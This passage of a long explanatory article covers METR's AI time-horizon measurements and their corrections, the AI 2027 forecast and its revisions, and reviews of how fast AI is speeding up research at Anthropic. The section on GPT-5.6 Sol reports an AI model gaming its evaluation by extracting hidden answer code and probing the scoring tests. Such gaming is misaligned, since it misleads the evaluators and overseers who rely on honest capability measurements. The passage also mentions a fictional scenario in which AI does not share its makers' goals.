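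Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate of time horizons than in any one model's horizon. If the task set contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, every model's horizon will come out too long, but the growth rate, which is what forecasters mainly need, will hardly change.

### From 16 hours to a month

METR has published several rates, and they differ mainly in how far back the data go. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for models released between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, with more tasks and newer models, METR found 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. (The full series then gave 196 days.)

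The 2025 paper forecast when the horizon would reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. After a month, a new employee is usually starting to be productive, and the researchers could not rule out that an AI system with a horizon that long would transform society or be capable of catastrophic harm. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings.

| Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval | Time for 3.4 doublings | Date if the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 |
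|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 days | about 700 days | April 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | about 440 days | July 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | none published | about 300 days | March 2027 |

The table's starting point of 16 hours is uncertain. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so 16 hours is a lower bound on the model's horizon. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the table should be one doubling time earlier.

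No choice of time window for fitting the trend is neutral, because the most recent models are the best guide to how companies build AI now, but there are few of them. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the faster trend because only seven leading models supported it. Their central forecast for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, but they noted that the faster trend would bring it forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

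So far the faster trend has been more accurate. Extending the seven-month rate from o3 would have given a horizon of about seven hours by May 2026, less than half of METR's lower bound for that month. This is a fair test of the old rate because the forecast came before the data, but it covers barely a year and doesn't show whether the faster rate will last.

### The corrections of 2026

METR revised its task set on 29 January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. The total rose to 228, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The announcement listed old and new values side by side, and METR published the data. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The trend line became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The change of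 tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, which determine the horizons of the best models, and relied on estimates for the rest. The larger task set also soon became too small, since METR (2026) described it as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report.

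Not everyone adopted the new rates. On 25 February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) still gave a doubling time of roughly seven months. That figure was correct for the whole series, but the article left out the faster recent rates that METR had published four weeks earlier. The International AI Safety Report also kept the slower rate, while AI Futures Project adopted a faster one. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) wrongly attributed a four-month doubling time to the original plot.

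The next correction fixed an error in METR's software, which had penalized steep curves and so made every fitted curve a little too flat. A flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length when a model's horizon is near the long end of the task set, so the error overstated the horizons of strong models. METR removed the penalty on 3 March, recorded the change in one line of the chart's update log, and explained it in full on 20 March (METR, 2026). The fix lowered recent models' estimated 50% horizons by up to 20%.

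The fix lowered the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on the chart at the time, to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR had added the model on 20 February, and five days later Coast FM wrote that the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". Anyone who copied the original figure that week would have had to check the chart again to learn of the reduction.

The error had little effect on forecasts. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays an extrapolated date by one month at the 89-day rate and by about two at the 207-day rate. By comparison, choosing the 207-day rate over the 89-day rate delays the one-month horizon by 400 days. METR calculated its January rates before the fix, so they are probably a few percent too fast.

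METR's explanation also showed how much Opus 4.6's estimated horizon depends on judgment calls. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them reduces the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. A task can also rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated how long it takes. Correcting for this reduces the estimate to about 7 hours 40 minutes, though METR regards the size of that correction as very uncertain. Making both changes reduces it to 5 hours 20 minutes.

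A model's measured time horizon can fall when the model does better. In one of METR's checks, the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and the formula can fit such failures only by flattening the whole curve. Removing them makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and nearly doubles the 80% horizon. METR says that reasonable alternative analyses mostly stay within its published error margins, which are very wide, and that the choice of tasks is the biggest source of uncertainty.

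### A model that cheated

In June 2026 METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the tests that METR would use to score it.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
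|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. That is about 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the 89-day rate. None of the three rules is obviously right. Cheating doesn't show whether the model can do the task, and discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks.

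METR said in its summary that it did not consider any of the numbers robust, and this time the press reported the warning. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the problem in their headlines. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the results barely usable. The failed measurement was itself the news, which helped. A reporter could easily have missed the March correction, which first appeared as a line in a log.

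METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but a conclusion that rests partly on the trend can't be used as evidence for it. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

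### Tidy tasks and real work

All these corrections concern how accurately METR measures performance on its own tasks. Many critics accept the measurements but doubt that they are a good guide to performance in real work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas an employee often has to work out what the problem is, deal with colleagues and satisfy a manager who can't say in advance what a good result is.

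When METR announced the first results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it said it was unclear how the rapid growth in time horizons corresponded to real-world impact. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. The author added that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and using a screen, partly because models interpret images poorly.

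In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark estimates of AI agents' abilities with their performance on real work. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had begun to publish on how often agents complete tasks given to them by the companies' own staff. Naam calculated that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

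Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, so the unadjusted gap is larger. He estimated his benchmark figures from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rather than using METR measurements of the same models. For these estimates, he used a rule of thumb that five more points double the 80% horizon. The last METR measurement he cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

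OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. METR's formula needs only two points to fix a curve. Using the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale) and taking the later figures to be from October gives these horizons:

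| | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October result at 80% matches Naam's, but the close agreement must be partly luck. The 80% time horizon is far shorter than the shortest task in either range, and it would have been 26 minutes if the agents had completed 48% of the two-to-four-hour tasks instead of 46%. Still, the check supports the size of his number and his claim that it has grown slowly.

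The 50% horizon, by contrast, grew by a factor of about 2.6 over the same seven months, doubling roughly every five months, close to METR's 131 days. On these figures, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks and hardly more dependable on short ones. Which matters more depends on how easily someone can check the work. A researcher who can spot a failed attempt in a minute and start another will get a lot out of an agent that succeeds half the time. If a failure is expensive or hard to notice, the 80% horizon is the better guide, though even an 80% success rate may be too low.

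### How much of the gap is real

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from measuring task length in two different ways. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, while a company's researchers probably judge a task by how long it would take someone who knows the code. When Kwa and colleagues compared the two on a small set of METR's software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. Dividing 33 by these ratios leaves a gap of about two- to sevenfold. Naam acknowledges the difference between the two measures and says it was thought to be as much as tenfold.

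This is a defense of METR's measurements, but not of how many people use them. Someone who takes "eight hours" to mean a day's work by an experienced employee is still overestimating the model several times over.

The success rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run its models. The company warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If staff now give the agents harder problems of the same length, the averages understate progress. The averages could also overstate progress if staff have learned to avoid the kinds of tasks the agents fail at.

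An 80% success rate is also hard for people to reach. In the 2025 study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different measure, the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But it becomes infinite once a model is more reliable than people at every task length, so very rapid growth towards the end is partly a result of the definition.

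A constant 33-fold gap would only postpone the forecasts by about five doublings, which is 15 months at the 89-day rate and just under three years at the 207-day rate. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore the more serious challenge. Kwa and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 2025, when they rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier half of the tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. However, even the messier tasks were ones a computer could score.

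The crucial limitation of these tests may be that they tend to cover the work on which models improve fastest. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* compares AI training to teaching robots in a simulator, which works well for walking but badly for hammering, because a simulated hammer doesn't behave quite like a real one. Companies can train a model quickly on work that a computer can simulate and check, and test designers also need tasks that a computer can check. If this is right, the gap between models' performance on tests and on other work should keep growing until companies find a good way to train models on that other work.

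METR has begun to test that kind of work. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Two weeks earlier, the group had published its study inside Anthropic, which *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes as heavily redacted. The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

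The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed the more creative tests, said he wasn't surprised. METR now has a baseline for judgement, but it will have to repeat the tasks with later models before anyone can estimate how quickly that ability is improving.

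## AI 2027: a scenario revised later, then earlier

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and based partly on METR's trend. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its coding and then its research. By the end of 2027 the systems are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual work, and they don't share their makers' goals. The government's decisions then determine whether humanity survives. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

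### How the authors made the scenario

Lifland told AXRP that the group wrote AI 2027 because it knew of no good scenario that followed the arrival of advanced AI from start to finish. The group began the first draft in January 2024 and revised it after feedback and wargames, exercises in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. Alexander wrote the story itself. The website's five research supplements included a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the coding in AI research far faster and more cheaply than people, and another of how quickly superintelligence would follow.

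These models didn't generate the story. Drafting began more than a year before METR published its time horizon trend in March 2025. A reader who defended the scenario said the timelines supplement was best understood as a check that the story didn't contradict reasonable assumptions. But the modelling did change what the authors believed. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028, though the story kept its original year. By AGI the group means AI that can match the best human experts at almost any intellectual work. He changed his median mainly because of an argument that Lifland and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic were developing for the timelines model.

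According to a record AI Futures Project compiled later, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from December 2022 until that revision, so it was his median when the drafting started. At publication, his median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the story, was 2030. The two versions of the timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for that milestone, and the forecasting company FutureSearch got 2032 using its own estimates in the model.

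None of the authors had 2027 as a median by then, but Lifland later wrote that most of their modal years were 2027 or 2028. Even calling 2027 close to the mode may make the story sound more typical than it was. Kokotajlo's method is to ask repeatedly what is most likely to happen next, and a reader who had heard him explain it pointed out that it produces dates earlier than the true mode. Suppose a story has ten steps, each of which most often takes one month but averages two because some drag on. Adding up the most likely durations gives ten months, but the most likely total is close to 20.

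### A physicist reads the code

The timelines model had two versions. The simpler one started from METR's 80% time horizon for the best model of early 2025, which was 15 minutes, and extended it to the length a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic set this at a month and a half of human work and Lifland at ten years. They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. In roughly 40% of the simulated futures it kept doubling at that rate, and in another 40% each doubling took 10% less time than the last. They then moved the dates earlier to account for AI speeding up AI research. The other version, which they preferred, used a shorter horizon and added estimates of the time needed to overcome several further obstacles.

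In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the supplement. It concentrated on the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6, so the total time for *n* doublings is

*T* = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

*T* stays below 45 months however large *n* becomes. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, and the starting point hardly affects the date. Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would add 36 doublings but only eight months. With a constant doubling time, those 36 doublings would take more than 13 years.

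A Reddit user had already tried the 15-nanosecond start in the forecast's code. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because arrival now came much later in the simulations with ordinary growth.

titotal accepted that a curve can be a useful approximation over a short period even if it eventually becomes absurd, but wanted evidence for this one and found little. One of the authors' arguments was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this pointed the other way, because shrinking delays make public progress look faster than the progress inside companies. There were also only 11 data points to fit. titotal drew two curves that matched them equally well, one of which gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

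The charts had problems too. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of a graph that they presented as the scenario's prediction, but the model had not produced it. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The version on the website left out METR's two earliest models and showed the latest model's horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15. The supplement also included a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but the code instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement.

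Kokotajlo and Lifland awarded titotal a $500 bounty. They withdrew the argument about release delays and apologised for the graph, which Lifland had compared with real simulations and found unrepresentative. They also agreed it might be better to drop RE-Bench. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't change their overall median significantly, and later added a visible note saying it might. In July Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and new evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

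Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed with titotal about how to forecast with so little data. They wanted to include every factor that matters, even if they had to guess its size, while titotal thought that extra guesses usually make a model worse. Kokotajlo and Lifland defended faster-than-exponential growth by arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. titotal doubted this because language models learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects. Kokotajlo and Lifland also thought it worth publishing the "least bad" model available, and challenged others to produce a better one. titotal replied that being the least bad doesn't make a model good enough to base life decisions on, and recommended plans that work under great uncertainty.

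Later data haven't settled the argument about the curve, because the two candidates had hardly diverged by May 2026. Without the allowance for AI speeding up research, ordinary doubling from 15 minutes in April 2025 gives an 80% horizon of 1.9 hours by that month, and the accelerating curve gives 2.4 hours. Both were too low, since METR measured three to four hours that spring. titotal was right that the data couldn't justify the accelerating curve, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the critique that AI would improve more slowly than the model assumed, at least on METR's tasks.

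### The revisions

The group changed its milestones as well as its dates. In December 2025 it replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, which is slightly easier to reach. The headline forecast of November 2026 is for the superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to reach than the automated coder but short of AGI. Dates in different rows of this table are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same milestone.

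| Date | Forecast | Old value | New value | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AGI, Kokotajlo's median | 2028 at publication, end of 2029 by August | around 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation, model output | dates from the April 2025 models | about 3 to 5 years later | New model that expects less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
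| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | late 2029 | mid-2028 | New METR data, a faster doubling time and a lower required time horizon |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Lifland's median | early 2032 | mid-2030 | New METR data and a faster doubling time |
| August 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | mid-2028 | November 2027 | New methods based on uplift and revenue, and a new grading of AI 2027 |
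| August 2026 | Automated coder, Lifland's median | mid-2030 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | even odds before 2029 | likely in 2027 | Mainly METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland | median around 2030 | likely in 2027 | Mainly METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

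The largest delay came from a change of model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back full coding automation in significant part because the group now thought its earlier models had overstated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. That part of the delay corrected the group's reasoning and didn't require AI progress to have been slower than expected. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved much less, from around 2030 in November to December 2030 in January. He had made most of his revision before the model came out, because events were running behind the scenario. Lifland relied on the model more, and moved his AGI median from 2033 to 2035 because of its early results.

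The new model kept the feature that titotal had disliked most in the old one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) criticised the model's extreme sensitivity to one parameter, which sets whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. Changing that parameter could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. The note suggested that time horizons were probably too poorly defined to settle whether growth is that fast, and that rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range much more.

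The April revision combined new evidence about AI with a change in judgement about what that evidence means. METR's revised task set and its tests of several new models showed time horizons still growing at the fast recent rate. Kokotajlo also made a judgement to cut the required time horizon from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who expected automated research even sooner, while noting that many other researchers disagreed.

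When the group switched to uplift in August, Lifland and colleagues listed Kokotajlo's inputs for a simple version of the method. He estimated that AI already made software engineers at AI companies twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

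The weak input was the present uplift, which Anthropic's staff put at about 4 on average in an April survey, while a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives an automated coder in autumn 2027, and a starting uplift of 1.04 gives one in spring 2030.

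Kokotajlo got similar dates from three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to every method. The group admitted that its members might have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing. Their forecasts still differed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of the automated coder was January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070.

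### The surprise in November

Less than three months later they all moved to 2027. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

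They used that surprise to make a new forecast, keeping only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because progress in the remaining futures was accelerating less sharply.

This is a risky use of a model that had just failed. It discards more than 96% of the simulated futures, so the forecast depends on the small, untested share that remains. The unexpected speed-up is also evidence that the model is wrong. If a rival model had given the same speed-up a 30% chance, the result would favour the rival by more than seven to one. Lifland and colleagues recognised the problem and looked for faults in the model's parameters and structure, but reached no firm conclusions.

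The group also used methods that didn't need the filter. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending self-reported uplift gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research was automated gave late 2027. These results make 2027 more believable than the filtered model does alone. But the group says the self-reports may be too optimistic, and the automation figures also come from Anthropic, so if the company misjudges its own progress, the error could affect several methods.

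### Grading the story

The authors included many numbers in the scenario partly so that they could check it later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure is an average over many measured quantities, each of which would score 100% if it had advanced exactly as fast as in the scenario. If everything continued at that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes all of 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

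The average depended on how they calculated it. Combining predictions within categories and then averaging the categories gave results between 58% and 66%, depending on the exact method. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower, less flattering figures and explained why.

A more serious problem, which the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out, is that the 65% average mostly reflected things like test scores and data centre construction, while measured uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level. Uplift matters more than the other quantities because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. If uplift alone determined the timing and had advanced at 17% of the scenario's pace, the leap predicted for January 2027 would begin in about 2035. Part of the shortfall arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of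 how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. Uplift was still behind schedule, but its pace is hard to interpret because the starting point changed.

Revenue was 80% of the prediction in that grading, and one author later told Second Thoughts that it had since overtaken the scenario. By August the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. It had dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the calculation and left out the computing power of China's leading company for lack of data. The largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI, which had hardly changed according to a survey. In the discussion that followed, a group member said they perhaps should have excluded this category because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves, and noted that excluding it would have given earlier dates. The argument is reasonable,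 but it would have carried more weight if someone had made it before seeing the result.

The scenario also includes events that no average captures. In the story, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects and given them priority for computing power by the middle of 2026. The authors saw no sign of this. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the overall level of security of the fictional OpenBrain, because neither company was yet secure against current AI agents, though they said the companies might compare better on protecting model weights alone.

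*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier check by an outsider, was more favorable. It found that nearly every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and described the scenario as about one month behind, while stressing that these were the easiest predictions to verify. But the scenario had covered only five months by then, and taking six months to make five months of predicted progress is a pace of 83%. This result is therefore closer to those of the authors' later checks than "one month" suggests.

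By November the ranking of hits and misses had changed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. A closely related quantity had been at 17% in February. Either AI's contribution to research grew extraordinarily quickly in nine months, or at least one of the two measurements was badly off. The February average alone didn't show how much of the forecast depended on a quantity that nobody could measure well.

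### The vice-president, Gary Marcus and the January headlines

In May 2025, weeks after the scenario was published, US vice-president JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said that he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on if the United States stopped. AI 2027 had described the dangers of such a race, which Vance saw as an obstacle to stopping.

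Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about current AI, saw the full draft and supplements before publication. He later called the scenario a work of fiction and some of its conclusions science fiction. The scenario does take the form of fiction, but the objection is weaker against its numerical forecasts, which could be reasonable even if every scene were invented. titotal's criticism of the curve challenges the forecasts more directly.

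When the group published its later dates, news outlets reported them as a retreat. In January 2026, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The business magazine Inc. wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline.

AI Futures Project responded with a long clarification, complaining that coverage had confused modes with medians and that several articles had implied the authors were once confident of 2027. Reporters had also mistaken the dates on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's opinion, when the page showed results from Lifland's inputs by default. The group wrote to each publication, but only one replied, and it denied any error.

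Newspapers correctly reported that the AI 2027 group had come to expect AGI later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. But the newspapers got the starting point wrong, since Kokotajlo had never published a forecast that made AGI in 2027 nearly certain. The group deserves some of the blame for that mistake, because most people remember only a report's title, and this one contained a year.

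The group then changed the website to display Kokotajlo's inputs by default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. These improvements were easy to make and would have been more useful in April 2025.

### The return to 2027

Commentators disagreed about how far to follow the November forecast. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility, and advised against any plan that would fail if it arrived later. Mother Jones reported that even in the AI safety community, most people thought the extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

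Naam thought the group should be revising its forecast in the opposite direction. He credited forecasters with many "stunningly accurate" predictions, but argued that the slow growth in OpenAI's data on real work is as much evidence against AI 2027 as against METR's trend. Those data cover tasks that OpenAI's agents complete, whereas the group relied mainly on the pace of research at Anthropic, so each side could be right about the quantity it looked at.

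thezvi's sharpest complaint was that many of the people revising their dates were making up for changes they should have made months earlier. Kokotajlo's published record makes it possible to examine this. A forecaster who has already taken account of what she knows shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, and then brought his dates forward in April, August and November. Seven revisions prove little, especially as the milestones vary, but runs like these are what one would expect from someone who responds to each piece of news a little too cautiously.

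Few forecasters have published enough to be criticised in this way. The group's record of Kokotajlo's views goes back to 2018, when his forecast implied a median of around 2070. The group published its code, which allowed titotal to find the fault in the curve, and paid for the criticism, which gave others a reason to look for faults. It also volunteered that the November speed-up had been very unlikely under its August model, which an outsider could have missed. These practices let readers find out why the dates were wrong, though they don't make the dates accurate.

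The group protected its credibility less well when it described how much of the forecast was judgement. After the 2025 critique, Lifland agreed that the authors had chosen many inputs by intuition and that this was a reason to distrust the result. He considered adding a prominent disclaimer, but hesitated because it might lead readers outside his intellectual circle to dismiss the work as useless. He said this might be motivated reasoning. He was candid, but readers are entitled to know how the authors made the forecast, even if some would then dismiss it.

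For policymakers, the worst omission was a clear statement of whether the forecast dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Until August 2026, the supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming no such slowdown. Policymakers therefore couldn't have known whether a date of 2030 already included the effect of a law they were considering. Since then, all the forecasts have described what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

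The November post stated that condition clearly and warned that the authors had hurried and might have made modelling errors. Its title was less careful, announcing that the intelligence explosion looked set to happen "in 2027 After All", while the text gave only a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If 2027 ends without such a system, newspapers can report a second missed date, and the authors will again have to explain that their probabilities allowed for it.

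## The November 2026 finding of faster AI research and the calls to pause

AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027 mainly because of METR's study of one company, Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Before then, outsiders had to rely on what Anthropic told them about how much AI was speeding up its research.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing how it tested the model. It also occasionally publishes a risk report, in which it argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model.

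In May, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had failed to consider whether AI might already be dangerous if it greatly sped up research but couldn't yet do all of it alone.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had since tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating an important field. With only the published evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's case relied substantially on material it hadn't published, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. People who read only the risk report therefore had no good way to check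 its conclusion, even though it was probably right.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. It warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's time horizon paper, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and calculated from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed, and he noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. The result depends heavily on the assumption about conciseness, because if AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase is really fourfold.

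Experiments would have given better evidence, but they were becoming harder to run. In a study that began in August 2025, METR (2026) paid 57 software developers $50 an hour and had them list their tasks in advance. It then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. METR considered the study's result too low because of who was willing to take part.

Anthropic's August risk report had two versions. In the public one, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's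 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

Few readers of the public sentence would have guessed that the company was so close to 2. "Not yet" was strictly accurate, since the figure was 1.97, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

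### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

On 12 September, a month after METR's researchers started work at Anthropic, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to Brinsa, his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He proposed that companies keep developing AI rather than pause, but slowly enough for safety measures to catch up.

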